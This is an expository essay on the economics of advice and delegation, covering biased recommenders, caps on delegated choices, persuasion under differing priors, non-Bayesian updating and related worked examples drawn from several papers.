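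This advisor shares his client's goal and knows the answer, but a client who simply followed his recommendation would be wrong in every row of the table. A dishonest advisor can use the same method. If he wanted her to reach 150 and knew that she wouldn't ask the assistant, he would say 220, and she would average that with her 80. Her expected utility could then be lower than it would be without his advice, because the guarantee against this holds only if she knows the advisor's rule and updates on it correctly.

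Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simple version of this policy in an online game with 69 participants, who forecast the outcomes of municipal projects as part of a university course. When participants saw recommendations from both an official AI system and a personal one, their final forecasts put a weight of 0.35 on their own first guess, 0.37 on the official system and 0.28 on the personal one. In some rounds, the official recommendation missed the true outcome by as much as the personal one did, but in the opposite direction, so the average of the two was exactly right.

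The average error in those rounds was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the official recommendation was unadjusted. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 15.4 in favour of the policy to 4.5 against it, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy works. Much of the error remained because participants held on to their own first guesses and didn't weight the two systems equally. The experimenters also set the recommendations using the true outcomes, which an advisor outside the laboratory would not know.

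## Handing the decision to a biased recommender

The prosecutor committed to his rule before he knew anything about the defendant, but a regional manager who asks headquarters for a bigger factory has usually made no such commitment. Headquarters can interpret his request with his motives in mind, or it can let him choose the size of the factory himself. Economists call the first arrangement *cheap talk*, because his messages carry no penalty and bind nobody, and the second *delegation*. A principal who delegates gives up the chance to reconsider, so the guarantee for obedient rules no longer applies, but she may still do better than she would by listening to him and making the decision herself.

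### A recommender who always wants a little more

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its best-known special case, the state θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the recommender sees it. The principal wants her action a to match the state, and loses (a − θ)². The recommender wants her action to exceed the state by a fixed amount b, his *bias*, and loses (a − θ − b)². Both know b.

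If the decision maker decides alone, her best action is 1/2, and her expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12 or about 0.083. If she hands the decision to the recommender, he takes the action θ + b. This is off by b in every state, so she loses b². Handing the decision over is better for her than deciding alone as long as b is below 1/√12, or about 0.289.

She would prefer to hear the action he wants and subtract b from it. But if he expected her to do that, he would name θ + 2b. If she then subtracted 2b, he would name θ + 3b, and so on. He can't convey the exact state to her in any code, because he would always gain by exaggerating slightly.

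### What he can say

A biased recommender can still be truthful if his messages are vague. With a bias of 0.1, suppose he says "low" when the state is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The decision maker responds with the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. In state 0.3 he wants 0.4, which is exactly halfway between her two responses, so he doesn't mind which he gets. He prefers 0.15 in any lower state and 0.65 in any higher state, so he has no reason to lie.

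Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium has this form: he reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. (Their proof that such equilibria exist contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*. The theorem itself was correct.) At each boundary, the action he wants must lie halfway between the midpoints on either side. This makes each interval longer than the one before it by 4b. With N intervals, the length of the i-th is

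1/N + 2b(2i − N − 1).

The first interval is the shortest and must have a positive length, which requires 2bN(N − 1) < 1. The largest N that satisfies this inequality gives the most informative talk possible. Within an interval of length ℓ, her expected loss is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Adding up ℓ³/12 over the intervals gives her expected loss from talk:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

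The first term is what she would lose if the N intervals were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. The last column of the table is for a limited kind of delegation, explained below.

| Bias b | Most intervals | Deciding alone | Talk | Handing over | Handing over with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
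| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

The recommender's messages never leave the decision maker worse off than deciding alone, because she reconsiders after each one, but they may not help her even when his bias is small. If she ignores everything he says, he has no reason to be informative, and she is right to ignore uninformative messages. Both would rather avoid this outcome. Her responses are correct on average, so his expected loss is always hers plus b², and before he sees the state he wants her to be as well informed as possible. If he could commit to a rule, as the prosecutor did, he would promise to reveal the state exactly. Both are worse off because he can't make that promise here.

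### Why handing over beats talk

Whenever talk conveys any information, N is at least 2, so (N² − 1)/3 is at least 1. Her loss from talk is then at least b² + 1/(12N²), which exceeds her loss of b² from handing over the decision. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with him, unless their conflict is too large relative to her uncertainty. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* states a stronger version of his conclusion, that delegation is better whenever informative talk is possible.

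When the recommender's bias is between 0.25 and 0.289, the principal should let him decide, even though she should ignore his advice if she decides herself. He would exaggerate if his advice could influence her, so she learns nothing from it, and her expected loss is the full variance of the state, 0.083. If he decides, the action reflects his information, and her loss comes only from his bias. At a bias of 0.3, that loss is 0.09, so she does better deciding herself.

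The threshold is higher when the decision maker is more uncertain. Suppose the right number of machines for a factory could be anything from 0 to 100, and the manager always wants 10 too many. The threshold is 28.9, so headquarters should let the manager decide. If headquarters already knows that the right number is between 40 and 60, the threshold is only 5.8, and headquarters should choose 50 itself.

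With only two actions, delegating the decision has no advantage over hearing a recommendation and then deciding. As shown earlier, following is then at least as good as deciding alone exactly when the rule is obedient. So if the principal would gain by delegating, she is also willing to follow the recommender when he names the action he prefers, and he has no reason to name the other one. Delegation has an advantage only when there are intermediate actions she could choose to correct for his bias.

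Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually lowers the principal's expected utility, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The recommender knows she can reject his proposal after seeing it, so he shapes it with that in mind. The principal does better by setting limits before he chooses than by keeping a veto.

### Capping his choice

Let the recommender choose any action up to 1 − b. In states up to 1 − 2b, he takes his favourite action and she loses b². In higher states he would like to exceed the cap, so he takes 1 − b. Those states run from b below the cap to b above it, and the squared errors over this range add up to 2b³/3. Her expected loss is therefore

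b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

With the cap, the decision maker's expected loss is below the 1/12 she would lose by deciding alone, for every bias b below 1/2. The difference is (1 − 2b)²(1 + 4b)/12. At a bias of 0.3, where handing over the decision without a limit hurts her, a cap of 0.7 reduces her loss to 0.054. As the bias approaches 1/2, the cap falls towards 1/2, and the recommender's action approaches the one she would have chosen alone.

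A cap of 1 − b is best for the decision maker. Raising a cap c slightly raises the recommender's action in the states where the cap binds, and it changes the decision maker's expected loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This rate is negative when c is below 1 − b and positive when c is above it, so her loss is smallest at 1 − b. At that cap, the states in which it binds average 1 − b, so if she learned only that the recommender had hit the cap, she would not change his choice.

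Bengt Holmström studied this problem in 1977. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give a short proof that a cap is the principal's best rule in this model without payments or random rules. Any such rule is equivalent to a menu from which the recommender picks the action closest to his favourite. In states where that action is at least as high as his favourite, she loses at least b². She can therefore improve on b² only by keeping the action below his favourite in high states, and a single ceiling does this best. With other distributions and preferences, the best menu can have gaps. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give conditions under which it is a single interval, and show that these conditions hold when the parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

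The cap works only if she keeps her promise not to interfere below it. Once he has chosen an action below the cap, she can work out the state by subtracting b, and she would gain b² by overruling him. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) study a principal who can't bind herself by contract but faces a long series of recommenders, and they find that delegation up to a threshold is optimal when the bias is small. The figures in the table suggest why. With a bias of 0.1, she gains 0.01 by overruling one recommender. If later recommenders respond by giving her only talk, she loses 0.022 more on every later decision than she would have under the cap. With a bias of 0.2, she gains 0.04 by overruling and loses 0.032 more on each later decision, so she has to care more about the future to keep her promise.

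### Other ways to use what he knows

Communication can be more informative if the recommender reports to a neutral mediator, who then recommends an action that the principal is free to reject. The mediator can blur the reports in ways that make exaggeration less rewarding. Jain and Roy take from Goltsman and colleagues (2009) the result that the best mediator reduces the principal's loss to b(1 − b)/3 for biases b up to 1/2. This equals the loss from handing over the decision when the bias is 0.25 and is lower for larger biases. At a bias of 0.3, direct communication conveys nothing, but the principal's loss is 0.07 with the best mediator, compared with 0.09 from handing over the decision.

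Even a biased mediator can help. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the information for his own purposes, yet the minister can be better informed than if she talked to the junior official directly. For some degrees of conflict, this arrangement is better than delegation.

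*Informational control and organizational design* shows that the principal can also gain by limiting what the recommender learns. Take a bias of 0.1 again, but let him learn only which fifth of the range contains the state. If it lies between 0.2 and 0.4, his best estimate is 0.3 and he wants 0.4. Reporting truthfully gets him 0.3 and exaggerating by one step gets him 0.5. These are equally far from 0.4, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. She then loses 0.2²/12, or 0.0033, a third of what she would lose by handing the decision to a fully informed recommender. This reverses Dessein's ranking, but she must control how precisely he learns the state, which she can't do if he already knows it.

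A principal may prefer a recommender who disagrees with her if the recommender has no special knowledge at first and has to investigate. Ilinov and colleagues give the example of a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Both want the right policy, worth 1, and the minister can learn which it is, but doing so reduces his own payoff. Suppose the president thinks one policy is right with probability 0.8, and learning reduces the minister's payoff by 0.3. A minister who shares her opinion would gain only 0.2 from a better choice, so he doesn't investigate and is right 80% of the time. A minister who thinks the policies are equally likely to be right would gain 0.5, so he investigates and is always right.

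Ilinov and colleagues find that when experts can choose how much to learn and about what, the best expert for a principal leans the same way as she does, but less strongly. This expert investigates more than a like-minded one would, but makes some decisions that the principal would have made differently. A suitable difference in preferences can have the same effect as a difference in beliefs. In their model, it doesn't matter whether the expert decides or only recommends, and choosing the right expert typically serves the principal better than restricting the expert's options.

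### News that changes the bias

A recommender's bias may depend on news that everybody hears. In the main example of Jain and Roy, headquarters must choose the capacity of a new product line. A regional manager knows the local conditions, but nobody knows future demand. The manager wants a larger division than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong, so a public study of demand also changes how far headquarters can trust his account of local conditions. The study can make his bias smaller after some results and larger after others, but it can't lower the bias on average, because under Bayes' rule his expected bias after the study must average out to his expected bias before it.

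Suppose demand is equally likely to be weak or strong. His bias will be 0.1 if it is weak and 0.3 if it is strong, and demand doesn't affect what headquarters wants. Without a study, he behaves as if his bias were 0.2. The table shows the expected loss under each arrangement, calculated with the formulas above, when headquarters sets the best cap for the bias it expects.

| Arrangement | No study | Study reveals demand |
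|---|---|---|
| Talk | 0.0608 | 0.0571 |
| Talk through the best mediator | 0.0533 | 0.0500 |
| Handing over | 0.0400 | 0.0500 |
| Handing over with the best cap | 0.0293 | 0.0313 |

The same free and accurate study helps a headquarters that listens to the manager but hurts one that lets him decide. Without a cap, the loss from letting him decide is the square of the bias, so replacing a bias of 0.2 with equal chances of 0.1 and 0.3 raises the average loss from 0.04 to 0.05. With the best cap, the loss also rises at an increasing rate at first, but it levels off for larger biases. Jain and Roy conclude that a headquarters with a cap should commission no study unless the conflict may be large. In that case, the most useful report certifies a large conflict, so that headquarters knows when to take away the manager's discretion.

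A headquarters that relies on talk can often gain by making the study less precise. In the example, the best study reports strong demand in about 79% of the cases where demand is strong and gives a vaguer report in all other cases. After the vaguer report, the recommender's expected bias is 0.134, and the average loss is 0.0565. Jain and Roy prove that an optimal study never leaves the recommender at a bias where a slight increase would reduce the number of intervals he can distinguish. In one of their cases, the optimal study lets him distinguish either four intervals or two, but never three. They also computed the best study for a wide range of possible biases. In about 38% of cases, it disclosed some of the information but not all of it. Skipping a number of intervals was best in only about 4% of cases, and studies with two such vague reports cut the loss by at most about 10%.

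These calculations assume that the manager and headquarters always settle on the most informative kind of talk. They also leave out the value of the forecast itself, which matters if demand affects how much capacity headquarters wants. Jain and Roy show that headquarters can preserve that value by keeping the detailed data for its own use and publishing only broad categories, because the manager's incentive to exaggerate depends on what he can read.

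### When the principal doesn't know his goals

A principal who sets a cap at 1 − b has to know b. Herrmann and colleagues drop this assumption, with AI systems in mind. Their states specify both the agent's utility function and his beliefs, which together form his *profile*, so the principal may be unsure of both. A principal values an expert if she is willing to hand him any decision, and total trust was the test for this when the expert shared her goals. The new test also covers what the agent wants.

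Their theorem concerns agents who are certain of their own profiles. The principal values such an agent if and only if he prefers one action to another whenever learning his profile would make her do so. So if she values him, she must roughly share his view of which events are more likely. For example, if he thinks rain is more likely than snow, she can't think snow is more likely than rain after learning his profile.

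Half of the proof is the same obedience argument, because under this condition the recommender's choice is always the best for the decision maker given his profile.

For the other half, suppose that on learning a certain profile she would prefer action a, but an agent with that profile would choose b. We can then construct a decision with two options. If the agent has that profile, the first option pays what a pays and the second pays what b pays. If he has any other profile, both options pay the same. An agent with that profile is certain that he has it, so he takes the second option. The principal would have done better by choosing the first in advance, so she doesn't value him. The construction assumes that actions can be combined in this way, and Herrmann and colleagues add a condition to handle ties.

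The recommender with a bias of 0.2 fails this test even though the principal gains by letting him choose freely. If he can choose only between the actions 0.5 and 1.2, he takes 1.2 whenever the state is above 0.65, but she prefers it only when the state is above 0.85. Her average loss is 0.096 if he chooses and 0.083 if she always takes 0.5. She would need an agent with almost no bias to hand over every possible decision, but she can hand over one kind of decision as long as she expects a gain on decisions of that kind. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people delegate in this way to financial advisors, whose fees they would rather not pay.

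### Two boxes

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between knowledge and misaligned goals with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice, the principal, receives the contents if she opens the box and nothing if she doesn't. On her own, she opens it and expects to receive 2 on average. Bob, the agent, first learns one of the two values not in the box. But he values opening it at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability.

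If Bob values opening the box at 4 more than Alice does, he opens it whatever he learns, so she expects 2, the same as when she decides alone. If he values it at 3 less, he opens it only when he has ruled out −5, and she expects 11/6. Delegating therefore gives her 23/12 on average, which is 1/12 less than deciding alone. If Bob shared her goals, she would expect 7/3. His information alone would therefore raise her expected payoff by 1/3, but his misaligned goals lower it by 5/12.

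Herrmann and colleagues also advise Alice against delegating, but they use a net score, the expected losses from wrong decisions minus the expected gains from right ones, where lower is better. They give Alice a score of −2 and Bob a score of −11/12. However, the gains in their list of Bob's twelve possible cases add up to 43/12, not the printed 32/12, which would make his score −22/12. Alice still has the better score after this correction, but the printed scores put her ahead by 13/12, when her actual advantage in expected payoff is 1/12. The expected losses alone give the right margin, since they are 21/12 for Bob and 20/12 for Alice.

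The score gives the wrong answer in Herrmann and colleagues' second example. The box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so Alice would leave it closed and get nothing. Bob again learns one value that isn't in the box. He values an amount of money at its square root, with a minus sign for losses, and he charges $50. In the outcomes the paper lists, Alice pays the fee only if Bob opens the box. His choices are worth $22.92 to her on average before the fee, but he opens the box half the time, so the fee costs her an average of $25. She therefore loses about $2.08 on average by delegating, although Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate. She would gain only if he charged less than about $45.83 for each box he opened. If she has to pay whether or not he opens it, she loses about $27 on average.

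### Agents who face different decisions

So far, the agent has made the decision that the principal would otherwise have made. Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's *reach*, meaning the decisions and options open to him. In their example, Alice and Bob share the same beliefs and goals, but Alice has access to only three boxes and Bob has access to five. Each faces one of their available boxes, chosen at random.

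| Possible contents | Expected payoff if opened | Best choice | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Either | Both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −5/3 | Leave closed | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5/2 | Open | Bob |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Bob |

Alice expects 2/3 if she decides alone and 1.9 if she delegates to Bob, who has better boxes to choose from but is no wiser than she is. She could therefore pay him up to about 1.23 per decision and still gain. If an agent's worst option is better for her than her own best option, she gains by delegating to him even if he wants to harm her.

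A trustworthy agent can also be a bad choice because of his reach, meaning the decisions he would face. If Bob had to open his two extra boxes and each reduced Alice's payoff by 5, her average payoff from delegating would be −1.6, even though he would still choose as well as anyone could. Herrmann and colleagues mention AI systems that might end up in high-stakes automated negotiations that their users would never have entered. A principal who values an agent knows that he will handle any given decision at least as well as she would, but she also needs to know which decisions he will face.

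## Wrong or differing priors

A manager who wants exactly what headquarters wants can still recommend an action that headquarters expects to lose from, if the two disagree about demand. Following an obedient rule is guaranteed to be at least as good as deciding alone when expected utility is calculated using the principal's own prior. Under someone else's prior, following the rule may be worse.

Suppose the principal in the matching example gives state 1 a probability of 0.3, as before, while the recommender gives it 0.6. Both want her action to match the state. The recommender sees a signal that is right 65% of the time in either state. His probability for state 1 rises to 0.74 if the signal is 1 and falls to 0.45 if it is 0, so he honestly recommends the action that matches the signal.

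| Policy | Expected utility by her prior | Expected utility by his prior |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Always 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Following him | 0.65 | 0.65 |

By her prior, following him lowers her expected utility from 0.7 to 0.65. By his prior, following him gives her more than the 0.6 from the best fixed action, and much more than the 0.4 from action 0, which she would take alone. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. His rule isn't obedient by her prior, because she gives state 1 a probability of only 0.44 after he names it. She also doesn't totally trust him, because no weighted average of his two possible probabilities for state 1, 0.45 and 0.74, equals her prior of 0.3.

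Following the recommendation is better than always taking action 0 if state 1 really occurs more than 35% of the time, so a long enough record of similar cases would settle their disagreement. If his higher prior came from evidence that she lacks, she should raise her own. Models of differing priors usually rule this out. In *Slow persuasion* (2019), for example, the two parties "agree to disagree", meaning that the difference doesn't come from private information.

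### The cost of a wrong model

A principal can also have the right prior but be wrong about the recommender. For example, the principal who mistook a 60% recommender for an 80% one lost 0.1 by following him. If she learned the facts, she would agree that she had lost by following him. One bound covers mistakes about both the state and the recommender.

Let P(ω, a) be the probability that her model gives to state ω and recommendation a occurring together, and let Q(ω, a) be the actual probability. The *total variation distance* between them is

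ε = ½ Σ |P(ω, a) − Q(ω, a)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and a recommendation. This is also the largest amount by which P and Q can differ on the probability of any event.

The expected values of any quantity between 0 and 1 differ by at most ε under P and Q. P exceeds Q by a total of ε on some pairs and falls short of it by the same total on the others, so the difference reaches its maximum of ε when the quantity is 1 on the first group and 0 on the second.

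Now suppose that her utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the rule is obedient according to her model. Let F be her utility from following and B her utility from the action she would take alone. Then

E_Q(F) ≥ E_P(F) − ε ≥ E_P(B) − ε ≥ E_Q(B) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the fact about expected values, and the middle step is the guarantee under her own model. Following the recommendation therefore lowers her expected utility by at most 2ε compared with deciding alone. Obedience also makes following at least as good, under P, as any other fixed action, so the same bound holds against the action that is best under the true prior. If her utilities range over an interval of length M instead of 1, the bound is 2εM.

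The bound is smaller if her model predicts a strict gain from following, because the error has to cancel that gain before she loses anything. With a predicted gain of G, she loses at most 2ε − G. If she also has the right prior, her estimate of the baseline is correct, and she loses at most ε − G. In the example of the 60% recommender, her model gives the four combinations of state and recommendation probabilities of 0.24, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.56, and the actual ones are 0.18, 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42, so ε is 0.2. Her prior is right and she expected to gain 0.1, so she can lose at most 0.1, and she does lose that much.

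A self-interested recommender may leave the decision maker no such margin. Under the prosecutor's rule, the judge convicts 60% of defendants, half of them guilty, and gains nothing by following the rule. Suppose that 5% of all defendants are innocent people whom she convicts and mistakenly counts as guilty. She is then right in 65% of cases, but would have been right in 75% if she had acquitted everyone, so she loses 0.10, the full 2ε.

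### Persuading someone with a different prior

A recommender who knows both priors can work out how the principal will react to any evidence. The principal's posterior odds equal the recommender's posterior odds multiplied by a constant, her prior odds divided by his. This is the two-state case of a formula in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), restated in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020). If her prior is 0.3 and his is 0.6, the constant is 2/7. To get her to take action 1, he needs evidence that would raise his own probability to at least 7/9 (about 0.78), but his 65% signal raises it only to 0.74.

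Alonso and Câmara give conditions under which a recommender gains from persuasion for almost every pair of differing priors, even if he could gain nothing under a common prior. Suppose, for example, that he only wants the decision maker's probability for state 1 to be as high as possible. Under a common prior, he expects her posterior to average out to the prior whatever he reveals, so he has nothing to gain. But if his prior for state 1 is 0.6 and hers is 0.3, he expects evidence to move her probability toward his. He calculates that his 65% signal would raise her average probability to 0.32, an 80% signal would raise it to 0.40, and revealing the state would raise it to 0.60. He therefore reveals the state, and her expected utility rises from 0.7 to 1.

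If he started at 0.1 instead, he would expect any evidence to lower her probability, so he would tell her nothing. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove a general version of this result in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Roughly, each of two people with different priors expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to his own prior. A later version, *Information Validates the Prior* (2020), applies this to persuasion. For a certain class of priors and tests, a recommender prefers less informative tests when the principal is already more favourable to his cause than he is. The principal can therefore learn more from an advocate who believes in his cause than from one who privately doubts it.

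When an advisor and a decision maker differ only in their beliefs, and the advisor can reveal the state, revealing it fully is best under either prior because the decision maker can then take the right action every time. *Slow persuasion* extends this result to an advisor who releases information over time. If the information is valuable and he is patient enough, he reveals everything, whatever the priors.

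Following a recommendation is less sure to help a principal whose prior is wrong if the recommender knows it is wrong. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, but the judge believes the share is different. The prosecutor still recommends convicting every guilty defendant and as many innocent ones as the judge will tolerate.

| Judge's prior for guilt | Innocent people he recommends convicting | How often she expects to be right | How often she is right |
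|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 80% | 82.5% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 60% | 53% |

If 70% of defendants are innocent, a judge who acquits everyone is right 70% of the time. A judge who is too suspicious of defendants does much worse than that, while one who is too trusting does better, because the prosecutor needs stronger evidence to persuade her to convict. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) finds the same pattern in a model of a client who misunderstands how two aspects of a problem are connected. The client loses when he overestimates the probability of states in which he and the recommender want the same action and underestimates the probability of those in which they disagree. The opposite error benefits him at the recommender's expense.

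### A recommender who has to guess her prior

The prosecutor can tailor his rule so precisely only because he knows the judge's exact prior. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, studies a recommender who doesn't know the principal's prior and evaluates each rule under the prior that would be worst for him. In an example from an earlier draft, a drug company designs a trial knowing only that the regulator assigns at least a certain probability to the drug being safe enough. Kosterina finds that a recommender who doesn't know the prior hedges by recommending approval in more states than he would if he knew it.

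A principal with private information poses much the same problem, because she has already updated on it before she hears the recommender. Suppose the judge starts at 0.3 but has heard her own witness, who moved her to either 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. The testimony has no value on its own, since she would acquit in both cases. But a prosecutor who doesn't know what she heard, and who plans for the harder case of 0.2, can recommend conviction for at most a quarter of the innocent. His advice gains her nothing if she is at 0.2, but if she is at 0.4, following it makes her right 85% of the time instead of 60%. On average she is right 82.5% of the time, compared with 70% if he had known her probability to be 0.3.

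The recommender may instead know her prior but worry that she will update it incorrectly. De Clippel and Zhang suggest that he plan for the worst posterior within some distance of the correct one. If the judge's posterior could be too low by 0.05, the prosecutor has to raise the correct posterior to 0.55 to be sure of a conviction. He then recommends convicting 35% of the innocent instead of 43%. A judge who makes no mistakes is right about 75% of the time and gains from following his recommendations, which she wouldn't if he hadn't allowed for mistakes.

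Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, list several other papers that do not assume a known prior, including Dworczak and Pavan (2022). Without any prior, the advice must be repeated, and the guarantees are then about regret.

### Overreacting and underreacting

Good's theorem assumes that the principal updates by Bayes' rule. If she doesn't, her gain from information can be measured by either the beliefs she holds when she acts or the correct posterior. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) distinguishes these two measures. Having information is always at least as good as having none when judged by her own beliefs, since she switches actions only if she thinks the new one is better. But information can hurt her when judged by the correct posterior.

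In Whitmeyer's example, two states are equally likely. A decision maker can take a risky action, which gains 20 in state 1 and loses 30 in state 0, or do nothing and get 0. The risky action is worth taking only if the probability of state 1 is above 0.6, so without information she does nothing. Good news should raise her probability of state 1 to 9/16, which is still too low to act on, and bad news should convince her that the state is 0. If she overreacts to good news and raises her probability to 5/8, she takes the risky action. She expects to gain 1.25, but her actual expected payoff is −1.875. Good news comes eight times in nine, so the information lowers her expected payoff by 1.67.

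If the stakes were a thousand times larger, she would make the same choice and lose a thousand times as much. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies an adversary who knows how she updates but doesn't see her evidence, and who picks the actions she can choose from. He can make an overreacting principal's expected loss as large as he likes, but he can't exploit one who underreacts, meaning that her belief always lies between her prior and the correct posterior.

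Information can't leave an underreacting principal worse off than deciding alone. Suppose she would have taken action b alone but switches to a after seeing some evidence. Then b was at least as good as a at her prior, and a is better at her new belief. The advantage of a over b changes at a constant rate along the straight line from her prior through her new belief. The correct posterior lies further along that line, so a is better there too, and she is right to switch. Whitmeyer credits the general result to Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023).

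Underreacting can still make her miss opportunities, and more information can then be worse than less. Suppose she faces the same risky action and always moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior. One report should move her to 0 or 3/4. On the good news she moves to 5/8 and takes the risky action, so she earns 5 on average over both results. A more detailed report should move her to 0, 5/8 or 7/8, with equal probability. When it should move her to 5/8, she moves only to 9/16 and does nothing, so her average falls to 4.58.

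People seem to underreact to information in some settings and overreact in others. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer cite a 2019 survey by Benjamin, which found that people mostly underreact when an experimenter spells out the prior and the signal. They also cite evidence that professional forecasters, households and investors overreact to news, perhaps because their problems are more complex. With two states and two signals, they note, someone with a wrong prior always overreacts to one of the signals, measured against the right prior. For example, when the judge who thinks 40% of defendants are guilty hears "convict", her probability of guilt becomes 0.5, but with the right prior it would be 0.39.

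### When obedience depends on the wording

Relabelling a signal with the action it leads to changes nothing for a Bayesian, but De Clippel and Zhang show that it can matter for someone who updates differently. Suppose three states are equally likely, and a principal can accept a deal that pays 1 in states 1 and 2 but loses 3 in state 3. She always gets report A in state 1 and report B in state 2, and in state 3 she gets either with equal probability. After report A, the correct probabilities are 2/3 for state 1 and 1/3 for state 3, so the deal loses 1/3 on average and she should decline.

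Suppose she exaggerates the evidence by squaring the probability of the report in each state before she applies Bayes' rule. She then gives state 1 a probability of 0.8, expects to gain 0.2, and accepts. The second report has the same effect, so she accepts every time and loses 1/3 on average. If a recommender replaced both reports with the word "accept", she would hear the same thing in every state, learn nothing and decline, even though she accepts after either report.

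For a broad class of updating rules and at least three states, De Clippel and Zhang prove that replacing messages with recommended actions works only if the updating rule maps straight lines of correct posteriors to straight lines of the posteriors the principal actually forms. A principal who differs only in her prior meets this condition, so a recommender can still simply tell her which action to take.

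A bias can even protect the decision maker against a recommender with other goals. De Clippel and Zhang consider a firm that decides how much to reveal about how well its product suits a customer. Suppose the match is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the customer can get 0.6 elsewhere. The firm recommends the product whenever the match is above some cutoff. If she is Bayesian, the firm sets the cutoff at 0.2, so that the average match above it is exactly 0.6, and she gains nothing. Now suppose her estimate is always halfway between the correct one and a pessimistic 0.4. The average match above the cutoff then has to be 0.8 before she will buy, so the firm raises the cutoff to 0.6. She now buys only when the match is better than her alternative, and gets 0.68 on average, as much as if she could see the match herself. If she gave the 0.4 more than two thirds of the weight, she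 would never buy and would get only 0.6.

That benefit depends on the firm responding to her bias. Bervoets, Faure and Renou argue that some non-Bayesian updating can outperform Bayesian updating in classical learning problems too.

### Too much information for a fixed rule

Some decision makers know how to update their beliefs but have committed to a fixed decision rule. Suppose a regulator approves a drug only if the probability that it works is at least 0.95, while the company that tests it wants the decision to be correct. After one study the probability is 0.96, so the regulator approves the drug and is right 96% of the time. A second study has a 60% chance of raising the probability to 1 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.90. With that study, the regulator would reject the drug 40% of the time, although it works in 90% of those cases, and would be right only 64% of the time overall.

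For rules that depend only on the posterior, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) show in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* that more information never hurts if and only if the expected loss from applying the rule is a concave function of the posterior. This means that a straight line between any two points on the loss curve never rises above the curve. The regulator's curve is not concave because her loss is 0.04 at a posterior of 0.96 but 0.9 at a posterior of 0.90.

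Iqbal and Rainforth also split the expected loss under a fixed rule into the loss that would remain even with the best use of the data and the extra loss the rule causes, which they call the incompatibility cost. An experimenter who ignores the rule when choosing what to study loses at most the incompatibility cost of the study he picks. For the company, the second study has an incompatibility cost of 0.32 and the first has none.

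Well-meaning advisors may therefore have a reason to say less. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that has the same objective as the user and chooses which facts of a case to show her. A *naive* user takes the facts into account without considering why the algorithm chose them. Suppose a house's value is the sum of two independent features, its location and its condition, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, and the algorithm can show at most one feature. If the two cancel out, showing either one moves a naive user's estimate from the correct 0 to 1 or −1, so the algorithm should show nothing.

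With this policy, a naive user's squared error averages 0.5, compared with 1 if the algorithm always showed the same feature. A *sophisticated* user, who knows the policy, makes no error because she can infer the hidden feature from the algorithm's choice. But a policy designed for sophisticated users can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. In an exercise with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, Guo and Spiess found that showing ten well-chosen features gave better estimates than showing all 43.

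### How well people judge their advisors

People often doubt that advice comes from its stated source. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show that such doubt can make a Bayesian look irrational. Their decision maker puts weight τ on the stated rule and the remaining weight on another rule she imagines. She may react less to a rare message than Bayes' rule with the stated accuracy would require, as when a colleague's email asking for money makes the recipient suspect a scam.

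If a principal has a prior of 0.3 and the alternative she imagines is a coin toss, she believes a recommender with a stated accuracy of 80% is right with probability 0.8τ + 0.5(1 − τ). This exceeds the 0.7 accuracy she needs only if τ is above 2/3. If τ is lower, she ignores him and keeps her baseline, but she misses a gain of 0.1 if her doubts are unfounded. According to Noor and Yang, an experiment by Hu (2026) found that 95% of subjects behaved as though they didn't completely trust the experimenter's description of their information.

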